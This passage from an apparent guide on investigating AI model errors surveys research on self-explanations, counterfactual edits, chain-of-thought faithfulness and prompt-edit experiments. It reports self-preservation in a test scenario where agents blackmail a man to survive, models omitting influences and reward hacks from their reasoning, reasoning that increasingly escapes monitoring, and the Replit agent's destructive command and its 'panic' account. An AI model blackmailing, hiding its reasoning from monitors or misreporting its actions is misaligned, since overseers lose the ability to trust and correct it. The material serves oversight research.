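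The people in these datasets are also easier to describe than most errors. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tried a similar test on odd or mistaken responses to open-ended prompts. An automated pipeline had investigated the causes of these responses by editing the prompts. The self-explanations of two ordinary Qwen models did not help any of five observers, which ranged from a small Gemma model to Claude Opus 4.8. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the difference in tasks may explain why their result differs from the favourable one. If so, their result is more relevant to someone investigating a strange error.

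The observers so far have been language models, but in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) studied 28 people. The participants saw GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question and predicted its answer to an altered version, first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. With 700 altered questions, each figure has a standard error of nearly two percentage points, so the gain may be due to chance. Their confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

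Explanations that stated a rule also covering the altered question helped these participants most. Explanations could also mislead. One compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant who read it inferred that GPT-4 would judge police work dangerous, which turned a correct guess into a wrong one. Language models acting as observers gained far more than the people did, about 30 points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. These observers could decline to guess, so part of their gain may come from guessing more often. Even so, results from automated observers may be a poor guide to what a person will learn from the same explanation.

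### Asking what would have changed the answer

An investigator can also ask the model for a counterfactual edit, with a question such as "What would have to be different for you to predict low risk?" The reply is easy to check by making the change and running the model again in a new conversation.

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) did this with seven models and three simplified datasets on incomes, house prices and heart disease. Each dataset contained every possible combination of two to four features, so they could run each model on all of them and find the smallest change that actually altered its prediction.

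When the researchers asked for any change that would alter the prediction, the models nearly always gave one that worked, but it was often far larger than necessary. Asked what would make a house worth more than $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 proposed the largest house in the dataset (five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet) 46% of the time. That answer is correct but gives very little information about how small a change would alter o3's prediction. When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, the models often proposed changes that were too small. On the income data, the share of changes that altered the prediction fell from an average of 97% to 36%. No model found the smallest change more than 32% of the time on any dataset.

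The failures do not seem to come from random variation in the predictions. For Llama 3.3 70B on the income data, 91% of the failed changes still failed under all 50 rewordings of the prompt. In 30 samples of a DeepSeek model's logged reasoning, the model never tried to predict its own answer and instead reasoned as though another system would make the prediction. Telling it to predict its own answer raised its success rate only from 21% to 23%.

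*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) reports better results for large models. The researchers asked ten Llama and Qwen models to edit film reviews and pairs of sentences just enough to change the model's own classification of them. The share of edits that worked rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size, and most edits stayed close to the original text. When the models were told to name the key words first and then edit them, the edits were smaller and closer to what human annotators had marked as important. However, fewer of them changed the model's classification, which suggests that a prompt can make an explanation look more sensible while making it less accurate.

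These results are compatible with the favourable ones, because the tasks require different amounts of self-knowledge. Suppose a model predicts heart disease whenever a patient's blood pressure is above 128, and its explanation for one such prediction is that 135 is high. An observer can use this to guess that the model would also predict disease at 160 and not at 105. To name the smallest change that would reverse the prediction, however, the model would have to identify 128 as its threshold. It might suggest 133, which changes nothing, or 90, which reverses the prediction but is a bigger change than necessary. Film reviews are easier, because replacing "terrible" with "great" will often reverse the prediction, and nobody knows what the smallest sufficient edit would have been. An explanation that names the right feature can therefore improve an observer's guesses on average, even if the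 model estimates poorly how far that feature must change to reverse the prediction.

### Training models to report causes

Since ordinary training doesn't reward accurate explanations, researchers have tried adding training that does. CREDIT, the method of Zhou and colleagues, uses the removal test to produce the training data. The researchers give the model a question with some outside information, which can be a user's suggestion, a retrieved passage, a search result or another AI's answer. The model answers and ends with its "RELIED ON" line. The researchers then rerun the question four times without the information to see whether it mattered. They replace only the last line of the original response with a correct one, and continue training the model on these examples (fine-tuning).

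Before training, Qwen3-8B credited none of the influential suggestions in the 105-question test, for a balanced accuracy of 0.49. After training with CREDIT, it missed 14% of them and wrongly credited 14% of the non-influential ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.86. On the larger set of questions that the eleven frontier models had answered, the trained model scored 0.79, higher than any of them.

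Part of this is easier than it looks because a model rarely arrives at a wrong suggested answer on its own. A rule that attributes the answer to the user's suggestion whenever the two match therefore also scores between 0.76 and 0.89, but users can already see whether they match. The harder test covers only answers that agree with the suggestion, where some models were swayed and others would have given the same answer anyway. On that test, CREDIT raised Qwen3-8B's score from 0.49 to 0.77.

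The model needed correct labels to improve, and it stayed at chance when the researchers gave each training example another example's last line. They also trained a version that acknowledged the influence in its reasoning. That version's reasoning reached 0.74, but its final answer stayed at 0.50.

Training on one type of information made the model worse at reporting others. Qwen3-8B's score on search results fell from 0.72 to 0.53 after training on user suggestions alone, because it had learned to credit either the user or nothing. Training on all four types helped with some new types, such as an answer hidden in the question's metadata (from 0.51 to 0.75), but barely helped with notes in the system prompt (from 0.62 to 0.63). Zhou and colleagues note that the same labels could teach a model to conceal what influenced it.

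Methods in this area often improve results in one setting but much less in others. Hase and Potts (2026) trained models to acknowledge a planted hint in their reasoning only when it had mattered. Karvonen and colleagues report that this method gained 35 percentage points in the hint setting but only 2 on a more general set of benchmark questions.

Karvonen and colleagues tried to get broader gains from more varied data. They showed a model one of its own conversations and asked whether a particular edit would have changed a particular behaviour. In one example, which involves a coding error, they asked whether the model would have described a function differently if the function's parameters had had other names. The model had to answer yes or no. The researchers had already tested each edit, and they counted yes as correct if the rate of the behaviour had changed by at least 50 percentage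 points, and no as correct if it had changed by at most 15. They trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 such questions and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000.

Both models improved on conversations they had not seen in training, including some from a different source, and on hint tests, which were not in the training data. They did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which read the same conversations without special training. Before training, when asked whether removing a user's opinion would have changed their verdict, Qwen3-8B almost always answered yes and the larger model almost always answered no. After training, Qwen3-8B answered yes in 82% of the cases where the opinion had mattered and 9% of those where it hadn't. The larger model still answered yes in only 11% of the cases where it had mattered.

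Yes-or-no answers help only an investigator who already suspects the cause, so Karvonen and colleagues also trained the models to write full explanations of their behaviour, with mixed results. The larger model's accuracy at saying whether a hint had caused its answer rose from 59% to 68%, but the smaller model did not improve. On unseen conversations, the explanations helped weak observers predict the model's behaviour but misled strong ones. The models had learned to name specific edits with confidence, but the edits were often wrong. The researchers think their tests may understate what the models had learned, since long conversations have many possible causes and an explanation may not address the one being tested. Still, an explanation that cites experiments that never happened could mislead an investigator more than a vague one would.

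### Whether the model knows more than an observer

Asking the model itself is better than asking another model only if it has privileged access, meaning that it can use information about its own workings that an outside observer with the same evidence cannot. To test for this, researchers usually train the model, A, and a second model, B, on the same examples of A's behaviour. A is called the self-trained model and B the cross-trained model. Both then predict A's behaviour on new tasks. If they relied only on the examples, they should do about equally well, so an advantage for A suggests that it is using something else.

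*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) introduced this comparison. The researchers asked models to predict simple properties of an answer they would give, such as its second character or whether a number would be even, without reasoning in writing first. Llama 3.1 70B was right about its own answers 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, trained on the same examples, was right about Llama's answers 31.8% of the time. When the task was to predict GPT-4o's answers, GPT-4o was right 49.4% of the time and Llama 36.6%. Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so the advantage doesn't come from one model simply being more capable.

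In a second experiment, they trained GPT-4o further to behave differently, without giving it new examples of predictions about itself. Its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. The researchers speculate that the model internally generates the start of its answer and then works out the property it was asked about. This would fit its failure to predict properties of longer outputs, such as the sentiment of a film review it would write.

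Mayne, Kang and colleagues cite this work in support of privileged access, while Karvonen and colleagues cite it as finding none in the hint setting. Both descriptions are accurate, because the advantage appeared on the simple properties but disappeared when the question was about influence. In one test of the kind of self-knowledge an investigator wants, Llama and GPT-4o each predicted whether Llama would change its answer if the user asked "Are you sure?" Llama scored 74.5% and GPT-4o scored 76.5%.

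More recent results also conflict. According to Karvonen and colleagues, Belinda Li and colleagues (2026) found privileged access in a hint setting, where models predicted whether removing a hint would change their answers. Karvonen and colleagues tested the same two models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, with their more varied edits and found none in either direction. They suggest that the effect may be fragile, or that a model may need many more examples to learn how it generally behaves before any inside information can add to that.

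Guo and colleagues (2026) also trained models to predict whether they would answer differently without a hint. They report in their title that self-explanation training "tracks behavioral change despite fixed supervision". This result resembles the second experiment by Binder and colleagues, in which a model's predictions changed when its behavior did. It is a different kind of evidence from a model predicting itself better than a cross-trained observer does.

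*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that even a clear win for the self-trained model may reflect inherent differences between the two models. Llama might generalise from examples of Llama's behaviour more accurately than GPT-4o does just because it is the same network, without examining any internal state. Binder and colleagues would count this as introspection, since they require only that the model report a fact that a stronger model with the same training data cannot. The size of the advantage matters to the investigator, and it appears to be small or absent for questions about what influenced an answer, so a second model that has read the transcript is about as good a source of hypotheses as the model itself.

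### Putting the question

Asking "Why did you say 60 days?" invites the model to justify its answer. Asking which passages in the conversation the figure depended on, and whether the answer would have been different without each of them, is more useful because the investigator can test the reply. It probably won't make the model's explanation more accurate. When Zhou and colleagues told models to name information only if their answer would have changed without it, Qwen3-8B's score rose from 0.49 to 0.51, and Qwen3-14B's fell from 0.80 to 0.72.

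If a question names a suspected cause, such as the outdated policy page, the model may agree just because the user seems to expect it. So it is best to ask an open question first, and to ask about the suspected cause in a separate copy of the conversation. Using several fresh copies also keeps each explanation from influencing the next and shows how much the reasons vary. Asking for the explanation together with the answer is riskier. *From Plausible to Actionable* cites evidence that this can make the answers less accurate.

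Yes-or-no questions need a control. If the model says its answer would have changed without the policy page, the investigator can ask, in another copy, whether it would have changed without the customer's "good morning". A model that answers yes to both may be answering yes to nearly everything, as the untrained Qwen3-8B did.

How far a reply should change the investigator's mind depends on the model. Suppose the investigator thinks there is a 20% chance that a user's remark changed an answer. Using the rates in the table above, these are the chances after the model credits the remark or fails to:

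| Model | Remark credited | Remark not credited |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56% | 19% |
| GPT-5.5 | 37% | 13% |
| GPT-5 mini | 21% | 17% |

An admission from Claude Opus 5.5 is worth following up, but the lack of one is almost no evidence. With GPT-5 mini, either result is little evidence. These judgments are based on published rates for short factual questions, so they are only a rough guide to other kinds of error. Most models have no published rates.

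It helps to write down the model's reply as a hypothesis, next to the edit that would test it, before reading it too many times. Participants in Hong and Roth's study became much more confident after reading explanations, but hardly more accurate. If there is time for only a few tests, it is reasonable to start with causes that several copies of the model name independently, or that a second model also names.

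Lemkin could have asked Replit's agent which tool result came just before the destructive command, and whether it would have issued the command if the query had returned the expected records. He could have checked the replies, unlike the agent's statement about panic.

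## Reading the reasoning written before the answer

An agent like Replit's may write several paragraphs about what to do before it issues a command. Researchers call this text the model's chain of thought, and the copy in the record is the logged reasoning. A reasoning model is one whose training makes it write a lot of this text before it answers. The text can be one of the causes of the output because it is written first, whereas a reply to "Why did you do that?" is written too late to be a cause.

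Writing also gets around the limit on what a model's early layers can use. Once the model writes down an intermediate result, it becomes part of the context, and the first layer can use it at the next token. A model that can't do a long calculation in one pass can therefore do it in stages, using the text as working memory.

However, the model does not have to use the reasoning it has written. The answer may already be fixed before the first word, in which case the reasoning is a post-hoc rationalisation even though it comes first. The answer may also depend on the reasoning while both are influenced by something not mentioned in the reasoning. These cases can produce text that looks the same.

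Some products show only a summary of the reasoning, often written by another model. A factor missing from the summary may still have been in the original. Most of the tests below need the original text.

### Cutting the reasoning short and adding mistakes

The simplest test is to stop the reasoning early and ask for the answer. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) did this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, using a 175-billion-parameter model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They cut each piece of reasoning after zero sentences, one, two and so on. If the model gives the same answer with no reasoning as with all of it, the reasoning probably didn't produce the answer.

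The researchers also inserted mistakes into the model's reasoning. In one question, 30% of a population own a television, and 24% of those people own at least four. The model had correctly multiplied the two figures and chosen 7.2%. The researchers had another model rewrite one sentence so that 24% became 20%, then let the original model continue. It calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%, so its answer depended on the written reasoning.

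The table gives results for five of the question sets. The last two columns are averages over the points where the researchers cut the text or inserted the mistake.

| Questions | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Answers changed by cutting | Answers changed by a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems (AQuA) | 28% | 43% | 44% | 52% |
| Logic questions (LogiQA) | 42% | 43% | 26% | 31% |
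| Exam questions (MMLU) | 68% | 71% | 12% | 21% |
| Completing a text (HellaSwag) | 71% | 66% | 12% | 23% |
| Easy school science (ARC Easy) | 96% | 96% | 2% | 7% |

The model's answers depended heavily on its reasoning in algebra but very little on easy science questions. On the logic questions, reasoning changed many answers without making them more accurate overall. In the text-completion task, it lowered accuracy, so the reasoning probably caused some of the wrong answers there. An investigator can check for this by rerunning a question with the reasoning turned off, if the model allows it.

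Lanham and colleagues also found that on most tasks, larger models' answers depended less on the written reasoning. The individual figures are from 2023, so they are weak evidence about current models. The tests are still useful, but a positive result shows only that the text affected the answer, not that it contains everything that mattered.

### Resampling from a sentence

Forcing an early answer can also mislead readers about which sentences mattered. Suppose a model needs a certain fact to solve a problem and always recalls it near the end. Every answer forced before that point will be wrong, so the earlier sentences, including the plan that led the model to look for the fact, will seem to have had no effect.

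Deleting a sentence and letting the model continue avoids this problem but creates another, because the model may simply write the same thing again. A replacement that the investigator writes by hand may be something the model would never have written, and it may ignore or correct it. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, therefore let the model write the replacements itself:

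1. Keep the prompt and the reasoning up to the sentence in question.
2. With the sentence in place, let the model continue to a final answer 100 times.
3. Remove the sentence and let the model continue another 100 times, discarding runs in which it begins with a sentence that means much the same.
4. Compare the answers from the two sets of runs.

For the comparison they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are:

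importance = Σ P(answer without the sentence) × ln [ P(answer without the sentence) / P(answer with the sentence) ]

The sum runs over all possible answers. If the sentence makes no difference, the result is zero. If the model is right half the time without the sentence and 90% of the time with it, and only one wrong answer is possible, the result is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51.

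Bogdan and colleagues applied this to a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model working on ten hard mathematics problems, each of which it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. They took one correct and one incorrect solution to each. Calculations seemed to matter most when they forced early answers, but when they resampled, the most important sentences were plans and second thoughts, such as those beginning "Wait". A calculation changes the answer the model would give if stopped there, but once the model has chosen a plan, it may do the same calculation in nearly every run.

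One of their problems asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model began by noting that each of the five digits can be written with four binary digits, which gives 20. The right answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three. An investigator who checked only the arithmetic would miss the mistake, because the multiplication is correct and the error is in the plan to count four binary digits for every base-16 digit.

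This method takes a lot of computation. These solutions had 144 sentences on average, so resampling 100 times from each sentence takes about 14,400 continuations per solution. As with a long agent transcript, the investigator can reduce the computation by first finding roughly where the error rate jumps, then testing individual sentences only there. The investigator also has to be able to restart the model partway through its reasoning, which companies often don't allow for their commercial models.

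### A stated motive that made little difference

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) uses resampling to study a harmful decision. In its main test scenario, an AI agent can try to protect itself by threatening to expose a man's affair. Some of the reasoning that led to blackmail contained sentences like "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". A reader would naturally conclude that the model made the threat to survive.

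The researchers collected 20 pieces of reasoning that ended in blackmail from each of four open models and resampled 100 times from every sentence. Since a model can return to an idea later, they kept resampling until the idea stayed out of the text. Statements about survival were the easiest to remove, usually taking one to four attempts. Removing them barely changed what the models did, with an importance of 0.001 to 0.003. A choice between two options that moves from 50% to 54% gives about 0.003. Sentences that formed a plan, such as one deciding to email the man about his affair, mattered more.

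Macar and colleagues conclude that the statements about survival are more like rationalisations than causes. This is good evidence about the sentences, but it doesn't rule out self-preservation as a cause. The threat to the agent stayed in the prompt in every rerun and could have affected the decision without the model writing about it. Testing that would require changing the prompt.

They also compared handwritten sentences with resampled ones. They inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concerns or other options at points in the reasoning where a change was likely to matter. Sentences that were handwritten, or taken from other models or other runs of the same model, had almost no effect on the final decision. When they instead resampled until the model itself wrote such a sentence at that point, the effects were much larger, and in some cases the blackmail stopped completely.

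In the blackmail scenario, handwritten sentences changed the plan in the next few lines almost as often as resampled ones (65% against 67%). The models therefore seem to have gone back to their original plan later. An investigator who tried only a handwritten sentence might have wrongly concluded that doubts make no difference.

### Influences that the reasoning leaves out

Resampling a sentence can't test a factor that never appears in the text. Turpin and colleagues in 2023, and Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic in 2025, used hint tests to look for such factors, and both found cases in which a hint changed a model's answer but the reasoning didn't mention it. Chen and colleagues found these omissions in reasoning models, which write more than a few sentences before answering.

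A planted hint is an unusual input, and models might describe ordinary influences better. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for omissions without planting hints. They wrote 4,834 pairs of yes-or-no questions comparing two things. The second question in each pair reversed the order of the two things, so a consistent model must answer yes to one question and no to the other. They asked fifteen models each question ten times.

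For example, the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River is south of Salar de Arizaro. The river is in India and the salt flat is in Argentina, so the answer is no. The model got this right in 198 of 200 runs. In one of those runs, it based its answer on which hemispheres the two places are in. When the researchers asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, the correct answer was yes, but the model answered no in 126 of 200 runs. This time it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents. It never acknowledged that the order of the names affected its answer.

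Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair of questions as unfaithful if the model's accuracy differed by at least 50 percentage points between the two and its errors matched a general tendency to answer yes or no to questions of that type. The share of unfaithful pairs was 13.5% for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it was allowed a small amount of reasoning. Claude did slightly worse when allowed much more reasoning, partly because it made up reasons to answer questions that it had previously declined for lack of information.

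The rates are low for the better models, but they cover only one kind of omission, in models that are now old. The cause is also not fully settled. Reversing the question might lead a model to recall different facts, and those facts might actually produce the answer. But the researchers found that a model's internal state partly encoded the lean towards yes or no before the reasoning began.

They also found models solving hard mathematics problems with invalid steps. When asked about those steps separately, the same model called them illogical. An investigator can check a suspicious step the same way, by pasting it into a new conversation and asking the model whether it follows. This can show that the step is wrong, but not why the model took it.

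Karvonen and colleagues investigated odd responses by editing prompts, and found omissions in Qwen3-8B's reasoning on more ordinary requests. One user had asked for a short story about two shows from a list of 14. With *Phineas and Ferb* first in the list, the model chose it in 30 of 30 runs and wrote in its reasoning that the show was a big hit. When the researchers moved the show to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30. The show was equally famous in both positions, so its fame couldn't explain the difference. Like the shoppers who chose the right-most stockings, the model gave a sensible reason but left out the effect of position.

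In another case, a user wanted an alternate history in which Woodrow Wilson was "the world's first fascist dictator". In 29 of 30 runs, the model wrote about a Wilson who sought peace. In 27 of the 30, the reasoning covered the story's geopolitics but not how to portray Wilson. In the other three, it described him as neutral and didn't mention that the user had asked for the opposite. When the researchers replaced his name with a fictional one, the leader sought peace in only 3 of 30 runs. The model's associations with the real Wilson had overridden the request, but nobody could have learned this from the log. Karvonen and colleagues chose both cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show how common such omissions are.

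### When the model needs the reasoning

Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that results like the hint studies were too pessimistic, because the models could have answered without writing out any reasoning, so the text could have been a rationalisation. They argued that when a task is too hard to do without writing, the important steps have to appear in the text. In their own experiments on hard tasks, an observer reading the reasoning could almost always detect what they were looking for.

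Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, tested this argument on four Qwen3 and Gemma 4 models. One task was to choose among ten thyroid conditions on the basis of 22 facts about a patient. They counted reasoning as necessary if the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without it. They then removed one fact at a time and measured how often the model was still right, using 1,000 or more samples where they needed precise rates. The calculation is the same as the one that gave 25 in 30 for Replit's agent:

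minimum share of correct answers influenced = (rate with the fact − rate without it) / rate with the fact

If a model is right 40% of the time with the patient's age and 30% without it, age influenced at least a quarter of the correct answers. If the model's reasoning includes the main influences on its answers, it should use age in at least a quarter of those correct answers. The researchers did not count reasoning that only repeated the patient's details as using them.

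They looked at cases where removing a fact lowered the rate of correct answers by more than eight percentage points. For Qwen3-8B, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct diagnoses, and a record entry called "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. The reasoning almost never used either fact, even though the model couldn't have reached the diagnosis without reasoning.

The patient's sex and the thyroxine entry influenced the model's answer mostly through its written reasoning, although the reasoning didn't mention them. The researchers tested whether the model had instead done the difficult part in writing and taken the fact into account silently at the end. They took reasoning the model had written when the prompt left out the fact, found the point where its answer stopped changing, and added the fact to the prompt while holding the reasoning fixed. This produced only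 about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry.

An experiment by Macar and colleagues suggests how this can happen. They gave a reasoning model exam questions with a hint pointing to a wrong answer and chose 40 cases in which it followed the hint without mentioning it. They cut off each piece of reasoning after each sentence in turn, added the text up to that point to the same question without the hint, and had the model finish from there 100 times.

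The model gave the hinted answer more often as it was given more of the old reasoning, and the rate usually rose gradually rather than jumping at one sentence. The hint had affected many small choices, such as which fact to recall and whether to reconsider, and the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the hint was present. A reader may not find a single bad sentence in such a log, because the bias is spread across many sentences that each look reasonable.

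Bürger and colleagues suggest that a factor should show up in the log if dealing with it takes many consecutive written steps, which would reconcile their results with those of Emmons and colleagues. A plan to move money through several accounts might require such steps, whereas a patient's sex can influence a diagnosis without the model working through its significance. I find this plausible, but it is still a hypothesis, and their experiments used models of at most 31 billion parameters. Their method also can't show whether a fact influenced one particular response.

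The log can still be useful. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Monitoring Monitorability* that reading a model's reasoning reveals more than watching its actions alone, and that longer reasoning tends to reveal more. They describe frontier models as generally but not perfectly monitorable. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommend reading the reasoning alongside other safety methods, but warn that its value may not last.

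### Problems solved without written reasoning

The argument from hard tasks depends on which tasks a model can't do without writing out its reasoning, and there are fewer of these than there used to be. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before release, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let people oversee models are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they expected.

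The Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技 reports one of AISI's measurements in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Without writing out any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models in the test could only solve problems that would take such a student up to about 6 minutes. If Astra gets one of the longer problems wrong, its log may not show where the mistake occurred.

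OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang et al., 2026) reports that models reason better without writing when their initial training has made them better at predicting text, and that some changes to a model's architecture also improve this ability. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), the blogger draganover collected further evidence for the link with text prediction. Since developers want better text prediction for other reasons, models will probably keep getting better at reasoning without writing unless developers deliberately give something up to prevent it.

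Wang and colleagues also found that later training can make models better at controlling what their reasoning contains. They call both abilities imperfect proxies for how much an observer can learn from the reasoning. However, more direct tests also suggest that observers can learn less from newer models' reasoning. *astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's document on Astra, which reports that Astra's reasoning contained less incriminating information about misbehaviour than that of earlier models.

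Training can also lead a model to leave a behaviour out of its reasoning while the behaviour continues. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's safety document for Gemini 4 Argon on a small experimental run in which the training process could see and reward the reasoning. During the run, the share of the model's reward hacks (ways of scoring well without doing the task properly) that went unmentioned in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run where the process couldn't see the reasoning, that share stayed about the same. Reasoning that mentions fewer hacks after training is therefore not necessarily evidence of better behaviour.

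### Using the log in an investigation

The log is most useful as a source of hypotheses. If the shop's chatbot wrote "The policy page gives 60 days" before its wrong answer, the investigator has good reason to test the policy page first. The investigator should also test the outdated list of questions, alone and together with the page, even if the reasoning doesn't mention the list.

The absence of a factor from the reasoning is not evidence that the factor had no effect, unless the model would usually mention that factor when it matters. For influences like list position or a patient's sex, the evidence suggests it usually wouldn't. A mention is also not enough to show that a factor mattered, as the statements about survival in the blackmail scenario demonstrate.

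Comparing several logs from the same prompt, including some that end in the right answer, helps to find the cause of a wrong answer. If 40 of 50 wrong runs adopt a certain plan early and only 3 of 50 correct runs do, the plan is a good candidate for resampling. With only one log, a reader can't tell whether its most striking sentence appears just as often in the correct runs.

Rerunning the prompt with reasoning turned off is an easy way to decide where to look next. If the same error is about as common without reasoning, it probably doesn't come from the reasoning text, and editing the prompt will probably help more than analysing sentences in that text. If the error mostly disappears, the reasoning is probably involved, and resampling is worth the effort.

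## Changing the prompt and measuring the effect

An investigator can find possible causes of an error in the model's own explanation and its logged reasoning, then test them by editing the prompt and running the model again. Singh, Kroiz and colleagues (2026), who investigated suspicious actions by AI agents, found this by far their most effective way to check a hypothesis. The main difficulty is that an edit usually changes more than the investigator intended.

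### From hypotheses to edits

The basic procedure has four steps:

1. Write down several rival explanations of the error, including dull ones.
2. For each explanation, find an edit that should remove the error if the explanation is right, and another that should leave the error in place.
3. Make one edit at a time and collect fresh samples from each edited prompt.
4. Score all the samples with the same yes-or-no question and compare the rates.

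An edit that would remove the error under every explanation doesn't show which explanation is right. For example, telling a chatbot to double-check its answer might help whatever the cause.

Thinking of possible explanations is often easier than choosing between them, which takes experiments. Karvonen and colleagues described four odd behaviours to two Claude models. Other researchers had already reported a cause for each behaviour, and that cause was among a model's first three guesses at least 60% of the time.

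### A function with misleading names

In one of Karvonen and colleagues' cases, a user asked Gemma-3-27B, a Google model, to explain a 50-line animation script. The script's randomNum function, which has parameters max and min, multiplies a random fraction between 0 and 1 by max, rounds down and adds min. With max set to 10 and min to 2, the multiplication and rounding give a whole number from 0 to 9, so the result lies between 2 and 11. Gemma described the range as 2 to 9. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 samples (87%).

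The table arranges some of the researchers' tests by the explanation they bear on.

| Explanation | Edit that should remove the error | Error rate | Edit that should leave it | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The names suggest limits | Rename the parameters a and b | 3% | Rename them upper and lower | 57% |
| The surrounding code is misleading | Show the function alone | 93% | Rename the parameters a and b | 3% |
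| Gemma avoids pointing out a bug | Ask it to find bugs | 43% | Rename only min, to offset | 7% |

The error was just as common without the surrounding code, which rules that code out as the cause. The names clearly matter, because upper and lower produced fewer errors than max and min.

It is harder to test whether the model was reluctant to mention a bug. Renaming both parameters to a and b doesn't help, because the function then has no bug to mention. Renaming only min is a better test, and it nearly eliminated the error even though max was still misnamed, since it isn't the maximum. The investigating agent instead rejected reluctance as the explanation because 43% of the answers were still wrong when the prompt asked for bugs, which is weak evidence because asking for bugs had halved the error rate.

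The pair of names seems to matter more than either name alone. Renaming only `max` to `a` lowered the rate to 17%. The two single changes had effects of about 70 and 80 points, while changing both names had an effect of 83 points, so here too the separate effects add up to more than the combined effect.

### What the result establishes

With 26 errors in 30 samples before the renaming to a and b, and 1 in 30 after it, the effect is 0.867 − 0.033, or about 83 percentage points. The uncertainty of a difference combines the uncertainties of both rates:

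standard error = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

This comes to 0.07, so a range of two standard errors either way runs from about 69 to 97 points. The approximation is poor for small samples and for rates near 0% or 100%. Its range for the renamed version alone starts below zero, which is impossible. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against such ranges with fewer than a few hundred data points, and discusses alternatives such as the Wilson score interval. Wilson intervals put the original error rate between 70% and 95% and the new one between 1% and 17%. Combining them gives an effect of roughly 62 to 92 points.

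An effect this large is clear from 30 samples per prompt, but smaller ones need many more. An investigator needs about 40 samples from each prompt for an 80% chance of detecting a 30-point effect, and about 390 for a 10-point effect. Testing many edits also produces false alarms. If 15 edits do nothing and each has a 5% chance of appearing to work, there is a 54% chance that at least one will. Rerunning the most promising edit on fresh samples guards against this.

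The experiment shows that the names caused most of the errors on this prompt, but not how they did so. By the calculation Bürger and colleagues used for diagnoses, the names influenced at least 96% of the errors, before allowing for sampling error. Gemma usually traced each step of the function correctly and then contradicted itself in the summary. The names may have influenced the summary more than the arithmetic did. Or the function may have resembled the many random-number functions in Gemma's training data that do stay between min and max, and Gemma may have repeated the usual description of those. Both explanations fit the results, and choosing between them would take evidence about the model's internals or its training data.

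The yes-or-no question counted an answer as free of the error if it never stated the range, so an edit could lower the error rate by making Gemma skip the subject. Reading the answers after an edit as well as counting them, and recording correct answers separately from answers that omit the range, would show whether this had happened.

### An automated investigator

The randomNum case came from CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), a pipeline in which language models do most of the investigation. It starts by giving the model under study thousands of prompts, mostly from a collection of real chatbot conversations, and sampling 30 responses to each.

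An investigator model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, then screens the responses and rates how unexpected the behaviour is from 1 to 5. It keeps behaviours that score at least 3 and occur in at least 30% of the responses. It also writes the yes-or-no question that will be used to measure the behaviour, and this question stays fixed afterwards.

An agent then runs 5 to 15 experiments. In each one, it edits the prompt and collects a new batch of responses, and a separate model answers the fixed question for every response. Finally, the agent reports which causes it supports and which hypotheses it rejects.

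Finally, a judge that took no part in the experiments scores from 1 to 10 how well they support the explanation. It checks whether the question captures the behaviour, whether each edit changed what the agent said it changed, and whether the experiments isolate the cause. For their evaluation data, Karvonen and colleagues averaged five such scores and kept investigations with an average of at least 8. The judge is the same underlying model as the agent, so it could miss the same flaws.

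The researchers think many of the reports are probably incomplete or partly wrong, so they rely on the measured rates. As with their training questions, they count a change of at least 50 percentage points as an effect and a change of at most 15 points as no effect. They discard the cases in between, which would include the request to find bugs. A measured change of less than 15 points does not prove that an edit had no effect, because with 30 responses per prompt, an edit with a true effect of 30 points has roughly a one in ten chance of measuring below 15.

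Three filters remove unsuitable cases from the evaluation data:

- A judge rejects vague causes. Small changes to a prompt might turn a story's heroine from Sarah into Anna, for example, for no reason that anyone could state.
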